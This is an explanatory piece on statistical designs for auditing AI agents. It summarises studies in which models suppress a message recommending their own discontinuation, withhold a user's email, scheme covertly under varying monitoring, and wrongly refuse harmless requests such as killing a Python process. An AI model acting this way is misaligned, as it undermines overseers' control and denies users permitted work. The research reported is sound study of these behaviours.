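If none of the fifteen factors mattered, testing each at the 5% level would still wrongly identify at least one as a cause 54% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by fifteen, which keeps that chance below 5% but raises the number of runs needed from 784 to about 1,430.

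The chance of missing at least one cause also grows with the number of causes. If four factors each have a 10-point effect and the audit has 80% power for each, it will find all four only about 41% of the time. Raising the power to 99% per factor increases this to 96%, but requires about 2,770 runs in total. A factor without a statistically significant effect may still have a small one. With 784 runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero is compatible with an effect of 6 points.

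The formula assumes that runs are independent, which is wrong if many of them share a wording. Suppose the auditor spreads the 392 runs with the "few left" notice over ten wordings, and the agent's response varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier example. The power to detect a 10-point average effect then falls from 80% to about 56%. Using forty wordings would raise it to about 73%, and using a different wording for every run would restore it to 80%.

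### Stopping early

The auditor has to choose δ before knowing how large the effects are. If the price effect turns out to be 40 points, most of the planned runs won't have been needed to find it. But checking the results every fifty runs and stopping when an effect looks significant produces too many false positives, because each check is another chance for noise to cross the threshold.

Molitor and colleagues adapt a method that lets the auditor check the results continuously. The auditor keeps a running score, called an *e-process*, for each factor. If a factor has no effect, its score has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the auditor stops. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a factor's score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor looks. With fifteen factors and a Bonferroni correction, the threshold rises to 300. For average effects, the guarantee is approximate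 and becomes accurate as the runs accumulate.

In the survey settings examined, the chance of stopping early was often above 50%, and the average saving was often more than 25% of the sample. However, the confidence intervals are wider than ordinary ones after the same number of runs. An auditor who wants to rule factors out as well as find them should stop when the intervals are narrow enough, because stopping at the first significant result can leave the other fourteen estimates imprecise.

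### Most combinations can go untested

Drawing 784 pages at random from 32,768 combinations gives about 775 different ones, or 2.4% of the total. This is too sparse for the auditor to compare individual combinations, but a main effect compares two halves of the data. CADIO's *You claim that factorial experiments make highly economical use of experimental participants* explains that the power of such an experiment depends on the number of participants at each level of a factor, so the number in each combination can be very small.

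NIST, the American standards institute, describes *fractional factorial designs*, which can use even fewer combinations by choosing them carefully. Sixteen pages can be enough to balance fifteen two-valued factors against one another. Running each page 49 times takes 784 runs.

In the sixteen-page design, the effect of each factor is mixed up with, or *aliased* with, the interactions of seven pairs of other factors, and running the same pages more times cannot separate them. For example, the badge could appear to matter because of an interaction between price and rating. Fractional designs like this one suit experiments in which each combination is expensive to set up. A script can assemble a new page for a purchasing agent at almost no cost, so there is little reason to accept the aliasing. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) generated every combination of its attributes, which was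 feasible because model calls are cheap.

### Interactions

Two factors *interact* when the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. To measure this, the auditor estimates the label's effect with and without the instruction to save money, then subtracts one estimate from the other. This comparison splits the runs into four groups, while estimating a main effect takes only two. Gelman shows that the interaction's standard error is twice that of the main effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many runs.

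| Label's effect without the instruction | Label's effect with it | Average effect | Interaction | Runs to detect the average | Runs to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +12.5 | +7.5 | 10 | 5 | 784 | 12,544 |
| +15 | +5 | 10 | 10 | 784 | 3,136 |
| +20 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 784 | 784 |
| +20 | −20 | 0 | 40 | no number suffices | 196 |

Gelman considers the top row a reasonable default for most research, because an effect worth calling a main effect is usually fairly stable. This assumption gives the factor of 16 in his title. An experiment with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large, and the interaction estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large. The bottom row is the matching case from earlier. Tests of single factors miss it, but an auditor who tests the right pair needs few runs to find it.

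The auditor rarely knows which pair to test. Testing all 105 pairs with a Bonferroni correction takes about 7,500 runs to detect a 10-point interaction with 80% power. An auditor with a smaller budget could choose a few plausible pairs in advance, such as each instruction and the page feature it mentions, and check any other interaction that appears in the data with new runs.

The factor of four depends on how the interaction is defined. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who promoted factorial experiments in the 1920s and 1930s, wrote that they measure interactions with the same precision as single effects. As Walwyn and colleagues explain, Fisher's colleague Frank Yates defined the interaction as *half* the difference between the two effects, which also halves its standard error. An interaction of 10 points by Yates's definition is 20 points in the table, so both definitions give the same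 number of runs for any given pattern of behaviour.

### What a model with main effects only leaves out

A model with only main effects describes the agent with sixteen numbers: a baseline and one effect per factor. It adds up the effects to predict how often the agent will choose Alder on a given page. This greatly simplifies the full response function, but some simplification is unavoidable with a few thousand runs.

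Walwyn and colleagues show that in a balanced design, adding interactions to the model changes neither the estimated main effects nor their variances. But predictions for particular pages may still be poor. If a low price already brings Alder's share to 97%, a badge that adds 10 percentage points on average can add at most 3 there. Strong factors will therefore almost always interact on the percentage scale, even if the agent weighs each feature separately.

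The averages also depend on the odds the auditor chose. Suppose the label adds 20 points when the instruction to save money is absent and nothing when it is present. With fair coins, the auditor will measure an average effect of 10 points. If 90% of the company's real orders include the instruction, the label's average effect across all real orders is 2 points. The auditor could include the instruction in 90% of the test runs, but then fewer runs would lack it, and measuring the instruction's 10-point effect would take about 2,180 runs instead of 784. It is often simpler to keep the coins fair and reweight the results afterwards, provided the auditor has estimated the label's effect separately with and without the instruction.

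Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, reviewed 27 factorial experiments from leading economics journals and found that 19 had ignored interactions. More than half of the results from those 19 lost their significance once the model included interactions. Some loss is expected, because the fuller model typically estimates a treatment's effect with the others absent, and less of the data bears on that effect. But a researcher who wants to know what a treatment does alone cannot assume that this equals its average effect across all combinations of the other treatments.

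### When to change one factor at a time

The same distinction matters when an auditor is investigating a particular order. If the agent bought from Alder on a page with a badge, a low price and a sponsored label, the company may want to know whether the agent would have done so without the badge. It can find out directly by rerunning that page with only the badge removed. An average over thousands of other pages could give a different answer. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend a similar design for researchers mainly interested in the separate effects of treatments: leaving the combined-treatment groups empty and putting all the participants into the other groups.

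The work of setting up each version can also favour changing one factor at a time. Collins, Dziak and Li (2009), in *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables*, advise researchers to weigh the number of experimental conditions against their scientific aims and budget. On a live marketplace, where changing a badge or a rating might require the platform's cooperation, it may be feasible to create sixteen versions of a page but not hundreds.

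Changing one factor at a time works especially well when the agent is nearly deterministic and its choice depends on several conditions at once. Suppose it buys from Alder only if Alder is cheaper, has a higher rating, has more reviews, ships free and accepts returns. If a fair coin sets each factor, all five conditions hold in about one run out of 32, so 240 runs would produce only seven or eight purchases from Alder. If the auditor instead starts from a page where all five hold and changes each of the fifteen factors in turn, the choice switches for the five that matter. Running each version three times, including the original, would take 48 runs.

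The result depends heavily on the starting page. If Alder is more expensive and has a lower rating, no single change will make the agent buy from it, and the auditor will find no causes. Fisher argued for varying all the factors together because this measures each effect under many conditions, which gives conclusions a "wider inductive basis". An auditor without a good starting page can use the random runs to find one on which the agent chose Alder, then make single changes from there.

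## What randomised experiments have found about AI agents

Several research groups have used this design on real agents, setting many factors at random before each run. In the largest of these experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute studied what makes language models misbehave in office work. Two other groups studied how agents shop, which is closer to the choice between Alder and Birch.

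### Twelve factors in eleven office settings

The institute's researchers looked for *unsanctioned* behaviour, in which a model acts on its own against norms or human intentions. Each of their eleven environments gave the model one opportunity for it. In one, the model picks out important messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the model can fail to send it. GPT-5 then judged each transcript against the researchers' written description of the unsanctioned behaviour for that environment.

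Järviniemi and colleagues called six of their twelve factors *strategic*. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, agents with very different goals will tend to protect themselves and avoid interference, so we can predict how they should respond to these six. The other six concern instructions and incidental details.

| Factor | How often each setting came up | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
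|---|---|---|
| **Strategic** | | |
| Stated goal in the instructions | present in 89% of runs | among the largest, an increase |
| Conflict between the model's goal and the humans' | present in 75% | among the largest, an increase |
| Threat to the model | replacement 50%, milder or other threat 25%, none 25% | direction less consistent |
| Human review of the model's actions | present in 25% | seldom large, direction inconsistent |
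| Whether the action would achieve its aim | it would in 85% | small |
| Claims about who can read the model's reasoning | eight versions | direction less consistent |
| **Non-strategic** | | |
| Instruction about unwanted or misaligned actions | warning against them in 15% | among the largest, a decrease with the warning |
| Instruction to act independently or consult humans | independence 70%, consultation 10% | among the largest, mostly as instructed |
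| Instruction on how to reason | six versions | mostly in the expected direction |
| Amount of irrelevant material | large in 80% | differs between developers |
| Date of the scenario | eight dates, equally often | no consistent direction |
| Name of the tag around the model's reasoning | eight names, equally often | very small |

The theorists would count randomising all twelve factors independently as one experiment. The researchers repeated this experiment for each of the 253 combinations of a model and an environment, with 628,653 runs in total. Each combination got between 122 and 9,844 runs, because the researchers did more runs where doing so would reduce their uncertainty most. About 6% of runs failed, nearly always because of faults in outside infrastructure, so the failures probably did not depend on the model's choices.

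In the assumed causal graph, each factor has an arrow to the model's action. The factors have no arrows between them because the researchers drew their values independently.

Uneven odds helped the researchers see more of a rare behaviour but made some effects harder to measure. By the sample-size formula, an 89/11 split needs about two and a half times as many runs as an even split.

Even so, many combinations of model and environment produced almost no variation in behaviour to analyse. GPT-5 never took the unsanctioned action in ten of the eleven environments. Llama 3.3 70B took it in 7,107 of 7,118 runs of an environment where the model reviews transcripts from copies of itself. If a model always does the same thing, the data cannot show which factors would change its behaviour.

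### How the logistic model works

The researchers summarised the results with a logistic regression, which gives the probability of the unsanctioned action as

P(action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − c₂(F₂) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))).

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the twelve factors. The fit gives each setting a number, such as c₁(F₁), which is positive if the setting makes the action more likely. The number b is a baseline for one model in one environment.

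The equation is easier to read as odds, the probability that the action happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = exp(b) × exp(c₁(F₁)) × exp(c₂(F₂)) × … × exp(c₁₂(F₁₂)).

Each factor multiplies the odds. If b is −3 and all the other terms are zero, the probability is 4.7%. Adding a goal conflict with a coefficient of 0.69 doubles the odds and raises the probability to 9.1%. Adding a threat with the same coefficient doubles the odds again and raises the probability to 16.6%.

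Järviniemi and colleagues preferred odds to percentage points because a change from 1% to 5% is more significant than one from 50% to 54%. Odds also help with the ceiling described earlier. Once a low price has brought Alder's share close to 100%, a badge can add few percentage points, but it could still be multiplying the odds by the same amount at every price.

The equation still cannot represent a factor whose effect reverses, like the sponsored label in the earlier example. In one exploratory test for interactions, the researchers checked whether the prospect of success mattered more when the model had a stated goal, when nobody was reviewing its actions or when it had certain reasoning instructions. They found no significant interactions and did not look further, partly because they expected interactions to be smaller than main effects.

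They estimated how much the equation missed. For a few combinations of model and environment, they took a random subset of the factor settings and ran each 29 more times. This showed how predictable the behaviour was once the settings were known. On average, an extended equation with extra terms for details of each environment captured roughly half of what was predictable. The twelve factors alone often captured much less. Interactions could account for part of the rest.

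### Goals mattered more than success

To compare strategic with non-strategic factors, the researchers fitted the equation with only the strategic factors, with only the others, with all twelve and with none. Let G_s, G_n and G_all be the improvements in fit over the version with none. The share of the explanation that belongs to the strategic factors is then

share = [G_s + (G_all − G_n)] / (2 × G_all).

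The strategic factors' share is the average of how much they improve the fit on their own and how much they improve it when added after the other factors, divided by the improvement from all twelve. If the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the others alone by 50 and all twelve by 100, then adding the strategic factors last improves it by 100 − 50 = 50 units. Their share is (60 + 50)/200, or 55%.

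The actual share was slightly over half, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. This is hard to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge, because the share depends on the settings they happened to choose. A sterner warning against misaligned actions would probably have lowered it. The share also varied greatly between environments, even similar ones.

The direction of the effects is easier to interpret. Across combinations of model and environment, 92% of the statistically significant effects of stated goals and goal conflicts were in the expected direction, towards more unsanctioned behaviour. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from one unusual model or scenario.

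Whether the action would succeed had little effect on the models' behaviour. If a model hides a message to keep news from someone, it should do so less often when that person will hear the news anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues take the small effect as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive this behaviour. But the cue was often subtle, whereas goal conflicts often took up several paragraphs. In one version, the cue was a calendar entry showing that the user would meet the email's intended recipient later that day. The researchers did not systematically check what the models believed about their chances of success, so some models may have missed the cue.

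Some findings depended on the model. Adding irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, decreased it in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's. Goal conflict had especially large effects on the Claude 4.5 models, and more capable models generally seemed more sensitive to it.

Much of that trend comes from the environment with the email about the chip purchase. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. This counted as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent, but it could also be sensible caution. When the researchers excluded this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models. One of those three was the transcript environment, excluded because many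 models had failed to read all of the transcripts and may have approved deployment by mistake.

The eleven environments come from only six basic scenarios, and some of the models wrote that they suspected a test. These are further reasons to be careful about applying the results to ordinary use.

### Circular analysis

The researchers had to modify some environments around a dozen times before the unsanctioned behaviour appeared. As in the earlier badge example, such tuning can bias the results. This is called *circular analysis*, because the way researchers select their test material produces the effect they then measure.

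Suppose a threat of replacement has no effect, but quirks of wording make one text in ten produce the behaviour in 20% of runs, while the other nine never produce it. A researcher keeps rewriting a scenario that includes the threat until the rate reaches 20%, and then deletes the threat. The edited text has a one in ten chance of having such a quirk, so its expected rate is 2%, and the threat appears to add 18 percentage points on average. More runs of the two texts would only confirm the difference, because their wording does produce different behaviour.

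Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on randomly drawn settings, so a helpful quirk was about as likely to appear without the threat as with it, and errors from such quirks tend to cancel out across environments. They also registered their questions and main analyses in advance.

The uneven odds weaken this protection. Because 89% of the random draws included a stated goal, the researchers were more likely to keep revisions that worked well with one, which would exaggerate the effect of stated goals. The bias is probably modest, because it should also have exaggerated the effect of success, which was small even though the action would have succeeded in 85% of runs.

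In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested five models in 400 scenarios for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal. They varied whether the model had a long-term goal or was under pressure, how much of its work was monitored and how much strategic guidance it received. With none of these present, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. A long-term goal alone raised the rate to 74–81% in four of the models, while pressure alone added 2 to 8.5 percentage points. Monitoring only the actions raised the rate by about 5 points in three models and hardly affected the other two. The assumed causal graph has an arrow from each factor to scheming. The theorists would count this as one experiment on four factors, tested in seven fixed setups. It would take at least 14,000 runs, with one run per scenario and model in each setup. The researchers kept only scenarios in which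 at least one model had schemed when given a long-term goal, and this circular analysis may explain some of the goal's large effect.

### Choosing among eight products

The same design works for purchases. Allouah and colleagues randomised positions, tags, prices, ratings and review counts in an eight-product marketplace, and analysed 11,640 purchases by three models. The theorists would count this as one experiment repeated on three agents, with 3,756 to 3,953 runs each.

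Their statistical model is a *conditional logit*, which extends the logistic equation to more than two options. Each product j gets a score U_j, which adds up contributions from its position, tags, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for anything else that makes the product attractive. The probability of choosing it is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k),

where the sum covers all eight products. With only Alder and Birch on the page, this becomes an ordinary logistic equation in which the difference between their scores determines the choice.

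The graph has an arrow from every feature of every product to the choice, and the equation has no interactions between features. The equation also assumes that a product that gains customers takes the same fraction of each rival's customers. Real agents may not behave this way, since a toothpaste that becomes cheaper could take a larger fraction of sales from a similar toothpaste than from a very different one.

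The table shows what the estimates imply for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Sponsored tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Platform's "overall pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
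| Scarcity tag | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

All three models favoured low prices, high ratings, many reviews and the platform's endorsement, and they penalised sponsored products. The scarcity tag had a statistically significant effect only on Gemini. The models differed much more in the strength of their reaction than in its direction, and they also preferred different positions on the page. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. Placing the product in the top left corner gave only half of that increase.

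Telling the agents to ignore position did not substantially reduce this bias. The bias also persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list, so the page's visual layout cannot be the only cause. Telling the agents to ignore position and prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by endorsements. This suggests testing the purchasing agent's instruction to save money together with the badge, because the badge may matter much less when the instruction is present.

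The estimates also show what price change would match each feature's effect. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "overall pick" tag adds 1.060 to a product's score, and the price coefficient is −1.623 per unit of log price. A price increase of exp(1.060/1.623) − 1, or 92%, would therefore cancel the tag's effect. The same calculation gives 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Buecheler and colleagues measured such values directly, and the strongest sales lines they tested were worth far less, at most about 22%. Part of the gap may arise because a platform's endorsement influences agents more than a seller's sentence does. The comparison products matter too. The products in each of their pairs had the same ratings and specifications, so price was one of the few remaining differences and a small increase could decide the choice.

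The effect of a scarcity notice even differed in direction between the two designs. A scarcity tag made little difference or lowered sales in the eight-product marketplace, while the sentence "Only a few left in stock" increased purchases when the two products were otherwise matched. To learn how a "few left" notice affects orders from Alder, an auditor should therefore use pairs of suppliers that differ about as much as they do in real orders.

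Allouah and colleagues also tested the effect of product descriptions, which their main experiment had held fixed. They had a language model rewrite the description of one product in each category, and compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it. Market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three quarters of the individual changes were not statistically significant, but many of the rewrites could have had effects too small to detect reliably. For a product with a share of around 15%, 200 runs on each side give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 10 points, and a lower chance of detecting smaller changes.

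### How agents compare with people

Cherep and colleagues asked how agents' reactions compare with those of human shoppers. Their agents chose between two products on a shopping site. The experiment used 50 pairs of products and ten persuasive lines, and each line appeared on the first product, the second or neither, giving 1,500 configurations. The researchers tested 17 models on ordinary pairs, pairs with equal ratings, and pairs with equal ratings and prices. With some additional tests, this took more than 80,000 runs.

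They also recruited 30 people, who each made 50 choices between the ordinary pairs. The table gives the percentage-point change in the probability of choosing a product, for people and for five of the models.

| | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Persuasive line | Lower price, equal ratings | Persuasive line, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |
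| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 | −5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 20.4 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 75.5 | 53.3 |
| o4-mini | 11.1 | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 55.5 | 38.5 |

People's choices shifted by 4 to 10 points, while some agents' choices shifted by 90 or more. The factor that mattered most depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 Nano chose almost entirely by the order in which the options appeared, and Llama 4 Maverick preferred the cheaper of two equally rated products by 93 points. Several models responded less than people did to the persuasive lines when choosing between ordinary pairs of products.

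The human figures are imprecise. Only the effect of the persuasive lines was statistically significant. The estimated price effect was 9.4 points, but its 95% interval reaches above 18 points, so people may react to price considerably more than the estimate suggests. This imprecision is still too small to explain the gap between people and the most sensitive models.

The researchers assumed a graph in which order, rating, price and the persuasive line each directly affect the choice. But on ordinary pairs, they added the persuasive lines themselves and kept the site's ratings and prices. A product with a higher rating might also have had a better description, so an effect that seems to come from the rating might come from the description. The theorists would count the tests on ordinary pairs and equally rated pairs as the same experiment, since both leave prices unchanged, and the tests on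 equally priced pairs as another.

In the equal-price tests, agents largely lost their preference for the products that had been cheaper. This suggests that price itself had caused the preference, since agents drawn to something else about those products should have kept preferring them. The researchers ran no similar check on ratings.

Price mattered much more when ratings were equal, as the results for GPT-5 show. Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents follow a hierarchy, looking at ratings first and turning to price when ratings do not settle the choice. But an agent that adds up the effects of rating and price could produce the same pattern. Suppose a better rating adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing a product, a lower price adds 1 and a higher price subtracts 1. Among products with the better rating, the agent chooses the cheaper ones 98% of the time and the more expensive ones 88%,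 a difference of 10 points. When ratings are equal, the figures are 73% and 27%, a difference of 46 points, even though price has the same weight in both cases.

Other results fit the hierarchy better. In a separate test on six models, doubling the price had only a modest effect on choices, whereas an agent that adds up its reasons should respond more strongly to larger gaps. Statements about the user also changed how much other factors mattered. When the researchers told the agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations, an expert's recommendation had almost no effect. When they said that the user valued such recommendations highly, the agents followed them almost every time, and price and rating affected their choices much less. An audit of the purchasing agent that estimated only main effects would average over these two different ways of choosing.

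Percentages can also hide differences between effects this strong. Buecheler and colleagues found six sales-line conditions in which agents chose the promoted product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. An overall percentage can also make a strong preference for whichever product comes first look like indifference. If the auditor puts Alder first in half the runs, an agent that always takes the first supplier will choose Alder 50% of the time, so the auditor has to report the results for each order separately.

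### Which findings hold for newer models

Developers have since released newer models than those in these studies. The newest models in the institute's experiment were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the newest that Cherep and colleagues tested was GPT-5.

The best evidence on which findings carry over to other models comes from a revised version of the eight-product study, in which Allouah and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. These models were also more likely to choose products that were cheaper, better rated, more reviewed or endorsed by the platform, and less likely to choose those tagged as sponsored. Agents had become better at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but they still had strong position biases, which varied between developers and between versions of the same developer's model. A model update could drastically change which products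 sold most, even if the page stayed the same.

Buecheler and colleagues' audit, published in October 2026, again found effects of order and persuasive lines, but it tested mainly older models such as GPT-4o. It also tested Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each choice instead of text. Most of the sales lines had little effect on Jev's choices, but the strongest claims about how many other customers had bought the product still influenced them.

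For the purchasing agent, it is therefore reasonable to guess at first that price and ratings will affect a new model's choices in the same direction as in past results. Those results are a poor guide to the effect of page position, so the auditor would have to measure it again after each update.

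## Finding a few relevant factors among hundreds

In all of these audits, the researchers chose a short list of candidate causes in advance. But a company's purchasing agent may read pages of instructions, tool descriptions and a long product listing, and any sentence in them could affect its choice. An auditor who treats each sentence as a factor, either present or absent, can easily have 1,000 factors. If only a few matter and the agent is nearly deterministic, the auditor can find them in a few dozen runs with a sequential design, using earlier results to choose which sentences to include in each run.

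In the simplest case, the agent always makes the same choice on the same page. Its response function then assigns Alder or Birch to every combination of n two-valued factors. Computer scientists call the function a *k-junta* if it depends on at most k of them. They count *queries*, meaning combinations tried, and each query takes one run with a deterministic agent.

### The halving search

*Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Costa, 2017) describes a search that starts from two pages, A and B, on which the agent makes different choices. At least one of the factors that differ between them must be relevant. The auditor builds a mixed page that copies half of these factors from A and the other half from B. The agent's choice on the mixed page must differ from its choice on at least one of the original pages. The auditor keeps the mixed page and that original, which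 differ in only half as many factors. The auditor repeats the step until the two pages differ in a single factor, which must be relevant.

Suppose the agent buys from Alder only if Alder is cheaper (factor 1) and has the "top choice" badge (factor 6). Both conditions hold on page A, and page B has the opposite setting for each of the first eight factors.

| Page | Factors 1–4 | Factor 5 | Factor 6 | Factors 7–8 | Choice | Factors still in question |
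|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | as A | as A | as A | as A | Alder | |
| B | as B | as B | as B | as B | Birch | 1–8 |
| Query 1 | as A | as B | as B | as B | Birch | 5–8 |
| Query 2 | as A | as A | as A | as B | Alder | 5–6 |
| Query 3 | as A | as A | as B | as B | Birch | 6 |

The pages in queries 2 and 3 differ only in the badge, so the badge is relevant. To find another relevant factor, the auditor needs two pages that agree on the badge but lead to different choices. Both must have the badge, because without it the agent always buys from Birch.

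Halving a set of 1,000 factors ten times leaves a single factor, so finding three relevant factors takes about 30 queries. Testing all eight combinations of those three then gives the full response function, for a total of about 38 queries.

This count leaves out the search for starting pages. Bshouty and Costa show that 2^k × (ln 2^k + ln(1/δ)) random pages include every combination of the k relevant factors with probability at least 1 − δ. For three factors and a 5% risk of failure, that is 41 pages. The same pages provide starting pairs for all three searches and later fill in the eight-entry response function, so the whole audit takes about 71 runs.

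### Why no method can do much better

*Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (Atici and Servedio, 2007) gives a lower bound of order 2^k + log n on the number of queries, where n is the number of factors and k is the number that matter. The log n term comes from finding the relevant factors. Each query has two possible answers, so q queries can distinguish at most 2^q possibilities. With 1,000 factors, finding the relevant one takes ten queries even if only one matters.

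The 2^k term comes from learning the rule. Even an auditor who already knows the k relevant factors has to find out what the agent does in each of their 2^k combinations, because the choice in one combination may not help predict the choice in another. Three factors have eight combinations, ten have 1,024 and twenty have over a million. An auditor can test fewer combinations only by assuming something about the rule, for example that the factors' effects are additive.

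Bshouty and Costa raise the bound to order k log n + 2^k, which the halving search nearly matches. There are about 166 million ways to choose three factors from 1,000, and 218 rules that depend on all three. Distinguishing all these possibilities takes at least 36 queries in the worst case, so the halving search's 38 queries are at most two more than the minimum.

If an auditor has to choose all the pages in advance, the bound is of order 2^k × log n, so the two terms multiply instead of adding. Ignoring constants, the bound is 80 queries instead of 38 for three relevant factors, and about 10,200 instead of 1,124 for ten.

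### Rare combinations

Suppose the agent picks Alder only when ten particular sentences are all present. A random page contains all ten with probability 1/1,024. The agent has a 38% chance of choosing Birch on every one of 1,000 random pages. In that case, the halving search has no pair to start from, and the auditor may conclude that nothing on the list matters. Reducing this risk to 5% takes about 3,070 random pages.

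Choosing the pages more cleverly doesn't remove the problem. Bshouty and Costa point out that if some combination of k factors is never tried, an agent that always picks Birch gives the same answers as one that picks Alder only in that combination.

The search is much easier if the auditor has a record of an order on which the agent chose Alder. The page for that order contains the rare combination, so it can serve as page A. Starting from it, the auditor can find all ten sentences in about 100 queries.

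An auditor could also accept an account that is nearly always right. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that ruling out very rare "corner cases" may require trying every possible input. Under the probably approximately correct standard, a learner only needs to find, with high probability, a rule that errs on at most a small fraction of cases drawn from the same source as the training examples. "The agent always picks Birch" meets this standard here, since it is wrong on one random page in 1,024. But it would be a poor account of an agent in a marketplace where sellers write their own pages, because a seller who discovered the ten sentences could use them every time.

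### When the agent is inconsistent

Suppose the agent follows its rule in only 90% of runs. A single wrong answer can then send the halving search into a half that contains no relevant factor. The simplest protection is to run each page nine times and take the majority choice, which is wrong with probability 0.09%. Thirty queries then take 270 runs, with about a 3% chance of at least one error. The auditor can catch most of these errors by rerunning the last pair of pages, which should still lead to different choices.

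The number of repeats needed grows quickly as the agent becomes less consistent. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives a formula in which this number is proportional to 1/(½ − α)², where α is the probability of a wrong answer. If a factor shifts Alder's share only from 45% to 55%, α is 0.45, and each page needs about 970 runs to give an answer as reliable as nine runs gave before.

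The table compares the halving search with randomising all 1,000 factors at once. In the first two rows, the agent follows the majority of three relevant factors. In the last row, each of three factors shifts the choice by 10 points. The figures for randomising come from the earlier sample-size formula, corrected for 1,000 tests and set to give a 97% chance of finding all three factors. The search figures exclude the work of finding starting pages.

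| Agent | Halving with repeats | Theoretical benchmark for a noisy search | Randomising everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the rule | 30 | 30 | 160 |
| Follows it in 90% of runs | 270 | 56 | 260 |
| Each factor shifts the choice by 10 points | 29,000 | 4,100 | 4,100 |

With a consistent agent, halving takes about a fifth as many runs as randomising everything. At 90% consistency, halving with simple repetition no longer takes fewer runs. It still would if the agent required all three factors together, because each factor's average effect would then be smaller and harder to detect by randomising. For 10-point effects, randomising everything takes about a seventh as many runs as halving with repeats, because every run provides data on all 1,000 factors.

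The benchmark comes from *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), which treats the search as sending a message over a noisy channel. For long lists, locating one item takes on average about

log₂ n / (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and p is the probability of a wrong answer. The denominator is the information in one run, which is 0.53 bits when p is 10% but only 0.007 bits when p is 45%. Methods that approach the benchmark do not settle each question before moving on. They keep a probability for every candidate and update all of them after each run.

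Small effects are easier to find when the agent rarely picks Alder. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) extends the formula to such cases, and its leading term gives about 475 runs per factor for a shift from 5% to 15%, and 1,380 for one from 45% to 55%. Both results assume the choice probability changes in only one direction as the auditor moves through an ordered list. If two pages differ in several relevant factors, changing them one by one could switch the choice back and forth, which would violate this assumption.

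### Searches on language models

For decades, software engineers have used a similar search, *delta debugging*, to find the part of an input that crashes a program. It removes blocks of the input and keeps any shorter version that still causes the crash. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to harmless requests that language models refuse. They tested six models, including GPT-5, and used a separate model to judge whether each answer was a refusal. In one example, a model refused to explain how to kill a Python process running in the background. The search traced the refusal to the word "kill", and the model answered when the request said "terminate" instead. On two sets of wrongly refused requests, rewriting only the fragments the search found reduced refusals by 69% on average.

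Deleting arbitrary words often leaves nonsense, so the researchers removed whole sentences until only one remained, then removed single words from it. They also set the models to give their most likely answer, which reduces randomness.

Delta debugging finds one fragment that is enough to cause the refusal, rather than all the relevant factors. Every piece of that fragment is necessary for it to cause the refusal. As Zhou and colleagues note, a request may contain several such fragments, and a shortened request may be refused for a different reason from the original. If the purchasing agent picks Alder whenever the page has either a badge or an expert recommendation, running delta debugging on a page with both will return only one of them. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses the method to shorten the descriptions that determine when an agent uses a particular skill, assumes that the response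 is monotone, meaning that adding text never undoes the behaviour. This assumption would fail if adding a sponsored label deterred the agent from picking a product.

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened the worked examples in a prompt that asked models to turn programming requests into logical formulas. To account for randomness, they rechecked every successful reduction and set aside those that gave a different result the second time. Across six models, they could remove 65% of the characters on average without changing the formulas. The figure ranged from 38% to 87% depending on the model and its randomness setting, so a sentence that can be removed for one model may be essential for another.

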